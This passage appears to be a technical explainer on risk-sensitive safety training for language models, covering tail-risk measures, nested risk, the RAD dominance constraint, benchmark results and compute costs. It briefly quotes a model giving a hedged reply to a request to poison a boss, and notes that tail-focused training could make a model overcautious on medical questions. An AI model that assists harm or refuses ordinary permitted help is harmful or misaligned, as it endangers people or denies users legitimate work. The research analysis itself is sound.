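One example shows how a looser setting can fail. A user asked the Pythia-2.8B version how to poison a boss. At the 20% setting, the model refused and suggested talking to the boss or looking for another job. At 80%, it again called the idea illegal and dangerous, but added that any attempt should have professional supervision and that the user should research the method first. The cost model scored the first reply 4.53 and the second −2.29. Liu and colleagues chose this example, so it does not show how often either kind of reply occurs.

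To rely less on the cost model that supplied the training signal, Liu and colleagues also had Gemma 4, a Google language model, score the Pythia-70M policies for safety. On the Safe RLHF data, the separately trained models beat the risk-conditioned policy in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons, depending on the share. Blends of two models beat it in 23.4% to 31.3%. Gemma 4's ranking was broadly similar to the cost model's, but it put the separate models slightly ahead.

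### Problems with the reported scores

Some of the scores that Liu and colleagues report can't be correct as described. The IMDB score is the probability that a review is positive, so it can't exceed 1. The Pythia-70M model trained with Risk-Averse RLHF at 90% has an average score of 0.69 on the worst 60% of its responses and 0.89 on the worst 80%. Out of 64 responses, those are the lowest 39 and the lowest 52. For both averages to hold, the 13 responses in between would have to average 1.49. Averaging over prompts and training runs doesn't remove the contradiction, because the maximum score is 1 for every prompt and run.

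The results for different model sizes are also suspiciously alike. Across the untrained model, the prompted model and the five versions of Risk-Averse RLHF, Pythia-2.8B beats Pythia-70M by the same amount in all 28 comparisons on each dataset. The gap is exactly 0.05 on Safe RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. Llama's 28 Safe RLHF scores are all between 0.11 and 0.13 above those of Pythia-70M. Yet separate training runs of the same model typically differed by about 0.2 on the Safe RLHF score, so the gaps between separately trained models of different sizes should vary more than this.

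Before this training, the worst 20% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses scored −2.70, barely better than the −2.83 of a raw text predictor less than a hundredth of its size. This is surprising because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model that its developer had already trained for safety.

These patterns may have an innocent cause, such as a mistake in preparing the tables. Whatever the cause, the results for the larger models don't independently confirm those for the smallest, and the close match between the risk-conditioned policy and separately trained models needs replication. Liu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can try to replicate the match. The derivation of the gradient doesn't depend on the tables.

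Even with reliable results, someone would have to choose the share. The share determines how much of the distribution the training tries to improve, but doesn't guarantee how good that part becomes. A setting of 10% therefore doesn't mean that 10% of responses may be harmful. Liu and colleagues say there is no accepted way to choose the share, in finance or elsewhere. They also warn that a user could loosen the setting to get less cautious answers, and recommend that developers restrict it to a tested range and log each choice in high-stakes uses.

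### Risk at each token

The methods above wait for a complete response and then ask whether it belongs to the worst share. A language model writes one token at a time, though, and a response may become risky long before it becomes harmful. A nested risk measure works backwards from the end of the response. At each step, it replaces the average over what might come next with a risk measure $\Phi$. For a response in two steps, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with a total cost of $C$, it is

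$$\Phi_{y_1}\Big(\Phi_{y_2}\big(C\mid y_1\big)\Big),\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \Phi_{y_1,y_2}(C)$$

for a static measure, which looks only at the total.

Suppose each step is a sentence. The first sentence has a 20% chance of taking the answer in a risky direction. If it does, the second sentence has a 20% chance of being harmful, which gives the answer a cost of 10. Every other answer has a cost of 0.

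- The average cost is $0.04\times10=0.4$.
- The static conditional value at risk at the worst 10% is $0.04\times10/0.1=4$, because four harmful answers in 100 share the worst ten places with six harmless ones.
- For the nested version, start with the second sentence. After a risky first sentence, the worst 10% of continuations are all harmful, so their value is 10. After a safe one, the value is 0. At the first sentence, the worst 10% of possibilities are all risky ones worth 10, so the nested value is 10.

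The nested measure is higher because each step takes the worst share of what the previous step kept. At a share of 10%, two steps can narrow it to 1% of responses. Over 200 tokens, even a share of 99% per token can be as severe as considering only the worst 13% of complete responses, since $0.99^{200}=0.13$. A developer therefore can't use a share chosen for whole responses as the per-token share, and the same per-token share can be stricter for long answers than for short ones.

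The entropic risk measure avoids this problem. Its nested and static versions are equal because the logarithm taken after one step cancels the exponential in the next. With $t=1$, both give 6.78 in the example.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) and Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (2025) give the same reason for preferring nested risk measures to static ones. With a static measure, the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas a nested measure satisfies a recursion that requires only the current state. Both papers also describe nested measures as more conservative.

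The first part of that argument is important for robots but weaker for language models. A robot's current position may not reveal how much damage it did on the way there, and a static tail measure depends on that damage. A language model's state is the prompt plus all the text so far, so it contains the whole history. The recursion is still convenient because it gives each possible next token its own value and lets training act at the point where a response starts to go wrong.

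### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

Zhang and colleagues combine a nested measure with Safe RLHF's goal of raising reward while keeping cost under a limit. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the text so far, and $a_t$ the next token. They first define the cost value of a token as

$$Q^c(s_t,a_t)=C(s_t,a_t)+\Phi_\mu\big(V^c(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad V^c(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[Q^c(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\mu$ controls the degree of risk aversion. For a language model, this first definition has a flaw. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is certain, and both conditional value at risk and the entropic measure leave a certain quantity unchanged. The risk measure would then do nothing. Zhang and colleagues' reformulated version applies $\Phi$ across the possible tokens that follow, which makes it effective.

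The reformulated version still averages over the current token. In the two-sentence example, it averages over the first sentence and takes the tail over the second, which gives $0.2\times10=2$. The static value is 4, so this mixture isn't always more conservative than the static version.

The method also needs a way to turn these values into a policy. At each token, the policy should favour high-value choices without drifting far from the reference policy. For reward alone, Zhang and colleagues show that the best solution is

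$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Q^r$ is the risk-aware reward value. Safety adds a cost term with a penalty weight $\lambda$, as in Safe RLHF. Solving their combined objective in the same way gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q^c(s,a)}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta}\right).$$

In the example, suppose both first sentences earn the same reward and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1. With ordinary averages, the risky sentence has a cost value of 2, and its probability falls from 20% to about 8%. With conditional value at risk at the worst 10%, its cost value is 10, and its probability falls to about 0.2%. The policy learns to avoid the risky sentence, even though four out of five answers that start with it are harmless. Such a method could therefore make a model overcautious. A first sentence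 that takes a medical question seriously may occasionally lead to a dangerous answer, but it also leads to most of the useful ones.

Zhang and colleagues consider it inadvisable in some cases to optimise both terms at once, so they follow SACPO and align the policy in two stages, first for reward and then for safety. SACPO uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method inverts a formula like the one for $\pi_r$ to recover the reward a policy implicitly optimises from the ratio between its probabilities and the reference policy's. Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment extends this relationship from ordinary rewards to risk-aware token values.

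They prove that, under their assumptions, repeated updates never lower the expected reward and keep the policy within its cost limit. The token values, however, are based on what the reference policy would write next, so they may not reflect the harm in any new kinds of continuation that training produces. The cost of an unfinished response is also harder to judge than that of a complete one, and in the tail version a few badly estimated continuations can determine a token's value.

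In tests on text generation and multi-turn conversations, Zhang and colleagues report high helpfulness, strong safety on several sets of harmful prompts, and a significant reduction in rare but severe unsafe responses. The two-stage training could also contribute to that reduction, since it is itself meant to improve the balance between helpfulness and safety. Isolating the effect of the nested measure would require comparing the method with an otherwise identical version that uses ordinary averages, with many responses to each prompt to detect rare failures.

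## Requiring lower cost across the whole distribution

Anyone who trains against a tail measure must first decide what share of outcomes counts as the worst, and Liu and colleagues knew of no accepted way to decide this. Dominance avoids the choice because it requires one model's costs to be at least as low as another's at every quantile. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues introduced Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which bases a training constraint on dominance. RAD compares the policy's costs with those of the reference policy, in this case the model after supervised fine-tuning.

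### The quantile gap

Dominance either holds or fails, so on its own it gives training nothing to improve gradually. Chittepu and colleagues instead measure how far the policy's cost quantiles lie below the reference's:

$$G(\pi)=\int_0^1\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq.$$

Suppose the policy's two responses cost −3 and 1, and the reference's two cost 0 and 2. In sorted order, the policy's costs are lower by 3 and 1, so the gap is the average of these differences, 2. If the policy's second response cost 7 instead, it would be 5 worse than its counterpart, but the formula would count that as zero, and the gap would still be 1.5.

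RAD maximises the usual reward, minus the penalty for drift, subject to

$$G(\pi)\ge\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Chittepu and colleagues set it to 10.

Adding a constant to every cost leaves the gap unchanged, so RAD doesn't need a cost model with a meaningful zero. This helps because the RAD paper describes training its cost model on rankings alone. But the constraint only limits cost relative to the reference, so it doesn't guarantee that the absolute cost is low. If the reference's worst 1% of outputs cost 15 on average, and a policy improves on this by 10 points, its worst 1% still cost 5 on average.

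RAD also pools costs over all prompts before comparing quantiles, so a better answer to one prompt can hide a worse answer to another. Suppose the reference's answers have costs of −2 on a medical question and 6 on a malware request. A policy with costs of 5 on the medical question and −3 on the malware request has sorted costs of −3 and 5. Each is lower than the matching value in the reference's sorted costs, −2 and 6, although the cost of the medical answer rose by 7.

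### From sampled costs to a policy update

A policy's exact quantile function is unknown, so RAD estimates it. RAD samples two responses to each prompt from the policy, scores them with the cost model, and pools the scores from all the processors to compute $N$ quantiles $q_1\le\dots\le q_N$ at fixed levels. It does the same for the reference to get $r_1\le\dots\le r_N$, and estimates the gap as the average of $(r_i-q_i)_+$.

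The same number is the minimum average penalty in an optimal transport problem, where the task is to turn one distribution into another with as little penalty as possible. A transport plan $P$ pairs the two sets of costs, with $P_{ij}$ the amount of probability that links $q_i$ to $r_j$, and each unit of probability incurs a penalty of $(r_j-q_i)_+$. Because the costs are numbers on a line and the penalty is convex, pairing them in sorted order always minimizes the average penalty. In the example with two responses, sorted pairs have penalties of 3 and 1, which average 2, while crossed pairs have penalties of 5 and 0, which average 2.5. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) presents dominance training in general as a one-dimensional optimal transport problem.

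Sorting is enough to compute the gap, but the best pairing can change abruptly when a cost moves slightly. Chittepu and colleagues smooth out these jumps by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(r_j-q_i)_+-\chi H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the plan spreads each cost over several partners, and $\chi$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the solution by starting from a table with entries $e^{-(r_j-q_i)_+/\chi}$ and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until each sums to $1/N$.

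In the two-response example, the smoothed plan puts 62% of the probability on the sorted pairs when $\chi=1$ and nearly all of it there when $\chi=0.01$, the value used in the RAD experiments. So at the smaller value, smoothing changes little when the best pairing is clear. It does not remove the kink in the charge where a policy cost equals the reference cost.

RAD then updates the policy with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to a weight. The weight is

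$$\tilde r(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,\mathbf 1\big[C(x,y)\le q_i\big],\qquad g_i=-\frac{\partial G}{\partial q_i},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward minus the drift penalty and $\lambda$ is the price on the constraint. Without smoothing, $g_i$ is $1/N$ if the policy's quantile is below the reference's and 0 if it is above. A response therefore earns $\lambda/N$ for every improved quantile at or above its own cost. If all 100 of 100 quantiles have improved, the lowest-cost response earns $\lambda$, a middling one earns about half of that, and the worst earns a hundredth. To reduce noise, the algorithm subtracts from each response's weight the weight of the other response to the same prompt.

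The exact derivative of a quantile includes a division by the density of costs at that point, which Chittepu and colleagues omit from this formula because the density is unknown. The bonus therefore depends on a response's rank, not the size of its cost, so the worst response in a batch gets the same bonus whether its cost is 8 or 800. This protects training from a few wildly overestimated scores, but it also makes training insensitive to how severe the worst outputs are. Omitting the division also weakens the tail's influence. On a bell curve, the density at the 99% quantile is about 15 times lower than at the median, so the exact formula would give that quantile's term about 15 times as much weight, relative to the median's, as this formula does.

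Between policy updates, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$. In its basic form the rule is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda-\gamma\,(G-\kappa)\big),$$

with a small step size $\gamma$. As in Safe RLHF, the pressure to reduce harm eases as soon as one summary number meets its target.

### Weighting the quantiles

The plain gap treats all quantiles equally. A developer who cares more about the tail can use

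$$G_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq,$$

with any of the weightings that define spectral risk measures, from equal weights for the average cost to a weight of 10 on the worst 10% for conditional value at risk. In the policy update, the weight at each level multiplies that quantile's term. With the weights for conditional value at risk, and all quantiles improved, every response outside the worst 10% earns the full $\lambda$. Inside the worst 10%, the bonus falls with rank towards zero.

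Let $R_w$ be the reverse gap, which is the same integral with $Q_\pi-Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the brackets, so that it adds up the quantiles that got worse. The two gaps determine the change in the corresponding risk measure exactly:

$$\rho_w(\pi)=\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-G_w+R_w.$$

If no quantile got worse, $R_w$ is zero, and a weighted gap of at least 10 guarantees that the risk measure fell by at least 10. Chittepu and colleagues call this universal control of spectral risk measures. However, each weighting controls only its own measure, and only full dominance would control all of them at once, so developers still have to choose a weighting, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

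They also tried a narrow bell curve of weight centred on the 90% quantile, which approximates value at risk, and the Wang distortion, which comes from insurance pricing. With the paper's formula and setting, the Wang weights add up to 2.85 instead of 1. After rescaling, the Wang weights put only 14% of the total on the worst 10% of outputs, compared with 19% for linear weighting and 27% for the power and exponential versions.

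### How a policy can pass and still do new harm

Suppose every output of the reference policy has a cost of −1.5, while the new policy's outputs have a cost of −12 in 99% of cases and 8 in the other 1%. The unweighted gap is $0.99\times10.5$, or about 10.4, so the new policy meets the limit of 10 even though it introduces severe harm. The whole gain comes from answers that were already safe. The reverse gap is only 0.095.

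If the harmful outputs cost 800 instead of 8, the gap is still 10.4, because the formula does not account for how much a quantile worsens. But the average cost rises to −3.88, only 2.4 points below the reference's, so the policy would fail an ordinary limit requiring a 10-point reduction in average cost.

$G_w$ is always at least as large as the reduction in the risk measure, because $R_w$ is never negative. Every policy that lowers the average by 10 therefore passes the unweighted constraint, but so do some policies that don't lower it that much. Taken literally, the constraint is weaker than the limit on average cost that it replaces, although Chittepu and colleagues wanted a stronger one. Each weighted version is likewise weaker than a direct limit on its own risk measure.

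Weighting the tail helps if the weight is concentrated enough. With conditional value at risk at the worst 1%, the constraint rejects the example policy because every quantile in that 1% got worse, which makes the gap zero. The experiments used the worst 10%. At that share, the policy narrowly fails with a gap of 9.45, but it would pass with a gap of 10.35 if its ordinary answers had a cost of −13 instead of −12. With the paper's settings, linear, power and exponential weighting all accept the original example, with gaps of 10.2 to 10.3.

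Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds when the reverse gap vanishes. They add that this gap shrinks during training and typically approaches zero near convergence. However, they report only the difference between the two gaps, which isn't enough to confirm that the reverse gap approaches zero.

The policy update supports this only indirectly. A quantile that is worse than the reference's has $g_i=0$, so the update doesn't act on it directly. In the example, the harmful answer, with a cost of 8, gets no bonus, while an answer with a cost of −12 does, which makes the harmful answer less likely. But an answer with a cost of −11 gets no bonus either, so the constraint doesn't train the model to prefer it to the harmful one.

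A developer could close this loophole by limiting $\rho_w$ or by adding a limit on the reverse gap. The reverse-gap limit would need weights on the tail or a very small tolerance, since the unweighted reverse gap in the example is under 0.1. The clipped average used in Rectified Policy Optimization, from Peng and colleagues, would also reveal the problem, because it rises from 0 to 0.08 when the harmful answers appear. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose Quantile-Guided Alignment, in which the user specifies the desired improvement at chosen quantiles of the reward. With a separate target inside the worst 1%, gains elsewhere could not offset a loss there.

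### Earlier training with dominance

RAD adapts its transport formulation from a method for ordinary preference training, which Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*. They start from a fixed dataset of responses that raters chose or rejected. For each response they compute the implicit reward $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. They then train the policy so that the rewards of the chosen responses dominate those of the rejected ones.

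With both sets of rewards sorted, $u_{(i)}$ for chosen and $v_{(i)}$ for rejected responses, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)})}\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes gains from shortfalls. The chosen and rejected responses needn't answer the same prompts. When they do, another version compares how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one under the policy and under the reference. Neither version samples new responses or uses a cost model, so the method controls the probabilities the policy assigns to responses in a given dataset, whereas RAD deals with the costs of the responses the policy generates.

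The two methods also treat shortfalls differently. Melnyk and colleagues minimise violations of dominance, so their loss puts the most pressure on quantiles where the chosen responses trail. RAD requires a minimum total gain and puts no direct pressure on those quantiles. The contrast is mild at the setting Melnyk and colleagues use, $\beta=0.01$. A quantile that trails by 10 gets only about 10% more pressure than one that leads by 10, so their loss is close to a comparison of averages unless the differences are much larger.

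Melnyk and colleagues mostly use plain sorting and hold the pairing fixed while computing each gradient. They also tried Sinkhorn smoothing and report that their method was robust to the choice, which suggests that RAD might also work without smoothing.

They tested the method on Merlinite-7B with UltraFeedback, a set of more than 60,000 preference pairs. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, the unpaired version scored 31.3% and the paired version 29.9%, compared with 27.4% for direct preference optimisation and 17.1% for the untrained model. AlpacaEval measures general answer quality, so these results give no evidence about rare harms.

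*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies dominance to the distribution across people instead of outputs, seeking improvement for all users when their preferences differ. Dominance leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, so *Beyond Expectations: Learning with Stochastic Dominance Made Practical* (Cen and colleagues, 2026) generalises it to compare any two, and tests the result in supervised learning, reinforcement learning and portfolio choice.

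### Results on BeaverTails

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned the model on Alpaca's instruction data and trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They then trained policies using RAD with seven weightings and using Safe RLHF, with three random seeds. Since the reference policy's average cost was about 0, they set Safe RLHF's average cost limit to −10 to match the gap RAD required.

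The cost model that supplied the training signal also scored the answers to the BeaverTails test prompts. It classified 55% of the reference policy's answers and 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The last two columns below compare each RAD policy with Safe RLHF. A positive number means RAD had the lower cost, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over seeds.

| RAD weighting | Share judged safe | Advantage in average cost | Advantage in the weighted measure |
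|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 7.92 ± 11.23 | 7.92 ± 11.23 |
| VaR, worst 10% | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | 56.61 ± 10.39 |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 5.74 ± 5.00 | 27.91 ± 14.99 |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | 9.45 ± 8.67 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 8.18 ± 11.04 | 22.16 ± 10.04 |

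Chittepu and colleagues left the weights unnormalised, so the advantages are not in points of cost. For scale, Safe RLHF's advantage over the reference in average cost was 138.51 ± 2.45. Weights that add up to 2.85 further inflate the Wang figure in the last column.

In the paper's own figures, two RAD models, those using uniform weighting and value at risk, had a lower share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper says that RAD models consistently gave more safe answers than the baselines. These two also varied most between seeds. The poor result for value at risk is not surprising, because a policy can satisfy a requirement near the 90% quantile while about a tenth of its outputs are still unsafe.

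Conditional value at risk gave the clearest gain. It reduced the cost of the worst 10% by 139.83 relative to the reference, compared with a reduction of about 83 for Safe RLHF, inferred from the figures. It did slightly worse than Safe RLHF on average cost, as expected of a method that concentrates on the tail. For uniform and power weighting, the advantage in the weighted measure is at most about as large as the variation between seeds.

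Safe RLHF trains with PPO and RAD with REINFORCE, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The uniform version of RAD is a better control for the weighted versions because it uses the same algorithm and, when no quantile worsens, is equivalent to limiting average cost. Its safe share of 0.92 was close to Safe RLHF's, which suggests that the weights account for much of the rise to 0.97, though this is far from certain with only three seeds and a spread of 0.05.

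Some of the safety gain came with a loss of helpfulness, as judged by the reward model used in training. All the RAD versions usually beat the reference policy, but against Safe RLHF the versions with conditional value at risk, value at risk and linear weighting won less often, while the other four were about equal. The policy with the safest answers had therefore traded some helpfulness for safety, as is usual. Power, exponential and Wang weighting are better evidence of a real improvement, because they reached a safe share of 0.96 without losing helpfulness relative to Safe RLHF.

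The tail-weighted version appeared safer even when it was unhelpful. Of its answers that scored below the reference policy's on helpfulness, 92% were safe, compared with 61% for Safe RLHF.

### Results on HarmBench

For a more independent test, Chittepu and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests that they had not used to train or select the models. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer in each pair was less harmful. The table shows RAD's results against Safe RLHF.

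| RAD weighting | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| VaR, worst 10% | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% ± 16.8 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 37.0% ± 12.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 49.7% ± 7.4 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% ± 7.0 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

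Five of the seven versions won more often than they lost, but only power and exponential weighting had margins that stand out from the variation between seeds, about 10 and 8 percentage points. Conditional value at risk, the best version on BeaverTails, led by less than 4 points. These win rates also don't measure severity in the tail, because a win counts the same whether the losing answer was slightly rude or dangerous.

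Against the reference policy, the versions of RAD won between 67.1% and 76.6% of comparisons, and Safe RLHF won 68.1%. The highest figure, 76.6% ± 3.7, came from the value-at-risk version, which had the lowest safe share and by far the highest average cost on BeaverTails. Either this version behaved very differently on the two sets of prompts, or GPT-4o-mini's judgements and the cost model's scores measured different things.

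Later work from the same research group makes the second explanation plausible. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, GPT-4o-mini rated answers to BeaverTails prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness on separate ten-point scales. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated reward and cost models. If GPT-4o-mini mixed the two qualities in the same way on HarmBench, RAD may have won some comparisons there because its answers were better written rather than safer.

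## The added computing cost

Picking the worst 1% from a list of costs takes very little computation. Most of the computation goes to the large networks that write and score responses, and to generating enough responses for a developer to see the tail at all. A method can add models to train, models to hold in memory at the same time, responses to sample, or delay for users once the system is running.

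The table counts a separate network for every role, although developers often use one network for several roles. Entries marked "measured" come from experiments, and the others are counts or estimates.

| Method | Extra training | Large networks in memory | Responses sampled | Extra delay at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF with PPO | None | 4 | Usually one per prompt | None |
| Safe RLHF | Cost model and second value model | 6 | Usually one per prompt | None |
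| Quantile Reward Model | 361 linear predictors and a gating network | 3 | Two per prompt | None |
| Ensemble of five reward models | Four more reward models | 8 | Usually one per prompt, each scored five times | None, unless the ensemble also filters responses |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | None | 4 | One per prompt, many of them discarded | None |
| Risk-conditioned training | Adapters and a threshold network, 8% more time (measured) | 4, using 15 GiB instead of 13 (measured) | 32 per prompt | Almost none |
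| RAD | Cost model | 4 | Two per prompt from the policy and two from the reference | None |
| Importance sampling, for testing only | None | Policy and judge | 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling (measured) | None |

### Models to train and hold in memory

RLHF with PPO normally needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, which lets PPO evaluate individual tokens. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second value model that predicts the cost of unfinished responses, bringing the total to six.

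Suppose every network has 7 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a network that isn't being trained takes 14 GB. A common estimate for a network in training is 16 bytes per weight, including gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to about 112 GB. The single-reward setup trains two networks and runs two more without training them, so it needs about 252 GB. Safe RLHF trains three and runs three, so it needs about 378 GB, or 50% more. Neither total includes the memory for intermediate results. The number of arithmetic operations also rises by about half, but the running time may rise by less. The policy still writes its responses one token at a time, and the extra networks don't slow that down.

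Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, a cost model and the policy in each of their three rounds, for nine major training runs in total. With only a single reward model and the policy to train in each round, there would have been six.

Sharing a network between models reduces these numbers considerably. In Chaudhary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the value model adds one layer of 768 weights and a constant to the policy's network. Their reward model for film reviews has roughly 67 million weights, compared with the policy's 117 million.

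Memory became a problem with GPT-J. One copy of its 6 billion weights takes 12 GB, so a policy and a reference policy fill 24 GB of a 32 GB graphics processor before training has stored anything else. Ordinary RLHF ran out of memory even though it trained only small adapters. Using GPT-2 as the reference solved this, but the drift penalty then pulled the policy towards a model that was worse at predicting real positive reviews, with a perplexity of 39.57 against 21.58 for the original GPT-J. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so one copy of the weights can instead act as both policy and reference, provided the developer wants the original as the reference.

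RAD and the Quantile Reward Model experiments don't need a value model, because they compare each response with the other response to the same prompt. So even with its cost model, RAD uses four networks, as ordinary RLHF does.

### A distribution costs less than an ensemble

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model puts 361 linear predictors on top of a frozen backbone. If the backbone represents each response with 4,096 numbers, the usual width for Llama-3 8B, the predictors have about 1.5 million weights in total, or 0.02% of the backbone's 8 billion. Predicting one score per attribute would take about 78,000 weights, so predicting distributions instead makes the last layer 19 times larger but hardly changes the size of the whole model. The gating network may well be larger than all the quantile predictors together, since it would have about 6 million weights if it had three hidden layers of 1,024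 units.

Freezing the backbone also saves training time, because each example goes through it only once. Dorka stored the resulting features and fitted all the predictors to them. The fitting still took enough computing that he capped the data at 60,000 examples per attribute, a quarter of the 240,000 available from UltraFeedback. He reports no timings.

An ensemble of five separate 8-billion-parameter reward models takes 80 GB of memory instead of 16, and five times as much computing to train and to score each response. Running the models one after another saves memory but not computing. The added computing is manageable when the members are small. The five 44-million-parameter models that Coste and colleagues typically used together had less than a sixth as many weights as their policy. The ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues also took the most computing, since each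 member needed its own pretraining run.

The savings from a shared backbone depend on which parts of the model each ensemble member keeps separate. If the members differ only in their final layer, they can all use the output of a single pass through the backbone. If each member has its own LoRA adapters, sharing the backbone still saves memory, but the adapters change the calculation inside the network, so five members need five passes.

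Quantile predictors are not a less expensive substitute for an ensemble, though, because they don't estimate model uncertainty.

### What the risk calculations add

Chaudhary and colleagues state that selecting the worst responses adds on the order of $B+B_0\log B$ operations per iteration, where $B$ is the batch size and $B_0$ the number of responses kept, without changing memory use. Keeping 52 of 128 responses therefore adds about 500 operations, compared with the more than a trillion needed to generate 128 completions of 48 tokens with GPT-2.

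That formula leaves out two larger effects, which work in opposite directions. By the end of the run, the policy was generating 128 responses for every 52 used in the update, so 59% of the generation and scoring contributed nothing to the update. But the updates themselves took less computation. PPO went over each batch four times, and over the whole run it processed about 27% fewer responses than it would have in ordinary RLHF. Which effect is larger in practice depends on how quickly the hardware generates text. Chaudhary and colleagues' timings don't show which was larger, because they are only averages across all the algorithms: 52 minutes for a run in general and 1 hour 43 minutes on RealToxicityPrompts, the largest dataset.

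RAD's Sinkhorn steps also add little computation. With 100 quantiles, the table of pairings has 10,000 entries, and rescaling its rows and columns 100 times takes roughly 4 million operations. A 3-billion-parameter policy needs about 6 billion operations to write one token. The weak smoothing in the RAD experiments may require many more rounds of rescaling, but even 10,000 rounds would take fewer operations than writing one token. The difficulty is numerical, because at $\chi=0.01$ a cost difference of 10 gives a table entry of $e^{-1000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The program therefore has to work with logarithms.

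RAD's extra sampling takes more compute than its mathematics. If it draws fresh responses from the reference policy for every batch, it generates twice as much text as the policy update needs. Since the reference policy never changes, a developer could score a large sample from it once and reuse the cost scores.

For risk-conditioned training there are direct measurements. Liu and colleagues timed Pythia-70M on one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

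| Training method | Extra weights | Peak memory | Time per 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Averse RLHF at one fixed share | None | 13 GiB | 1.30 hours |
| Share stated in the prompt | None | 14 GiB | 1.40 hours |
| Adapters in the attention layers | 0.74 million (1.05%) | 15 GiB | 1.40 hours |
| Adapters in the output layer | 2.03 million (2.89%) | 23 GiB | 1.50 hours |

Liu and colleagues describe memory use and time as close to those of Risk-Averse RLHF. That is fair for the attention adapters, but the output-layer version used 77% more memory and nearly filled the processor's memory. This is probably because its adapters produce a number for each of about 50,000 possible tokens at every position in the text, while the attention adapters work with much shorter lists of numbers.

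The 8% difference in time is uncertain because all the times appear to be rounded to a tenth of an hour. The true difference could be anything from almost nothing to 16%. Putting the share in the prompt took just as long as using attention adapters, which suggests that the adapters add little of the extra time. The count of extra weights doesn't include the small network that predicts the tail threshold, but that network has only about 130,000 weights and isn't used after training.

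Attention adapters add 8% to the training time of a single model, but they save time overall if the developer wants several settings. At these speeds, a run of 10,000 updates takes about 14 hours with attention adapters and 13 hours at a fixed share. Training five fixed-share models, one for each setting, would take 65 hours. For a developer who needs only one setting, the fixed-share model trains slightly faster and, on the published scores, is about as good.

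Liu and colleagues report that the overhead was also modest for Pythia-2.8B. The adapter formula gives about 20 million extra weights for that model, an increase of 0.7%.

### How many responses a tail needs

A batch of 1,024 responses, the size Dorka used for reinforcement learning, contains about ten from the worst 1%. The average of ten costs has a random error of about a third of their standard deviation, and halving that error takes four times as many responses. An estimate of conditional value at risk at the worst 1% is therefore noisy unless many more responses are generated, even though the formula itself is quick to evaluate.

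Estimating the tail separately for each prompt takes much more computing. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of eight prompts per update, 256 in total. To have ten responses in the worst 1% for every prompt, they would have needed 1,000 per prompt, or 8,000 per update. If time grew in proportion to the number of responses, 1,000 updates would take about 44 hours instead of 1.4, and the full run would take 18 days for a model with 70 million parameters.

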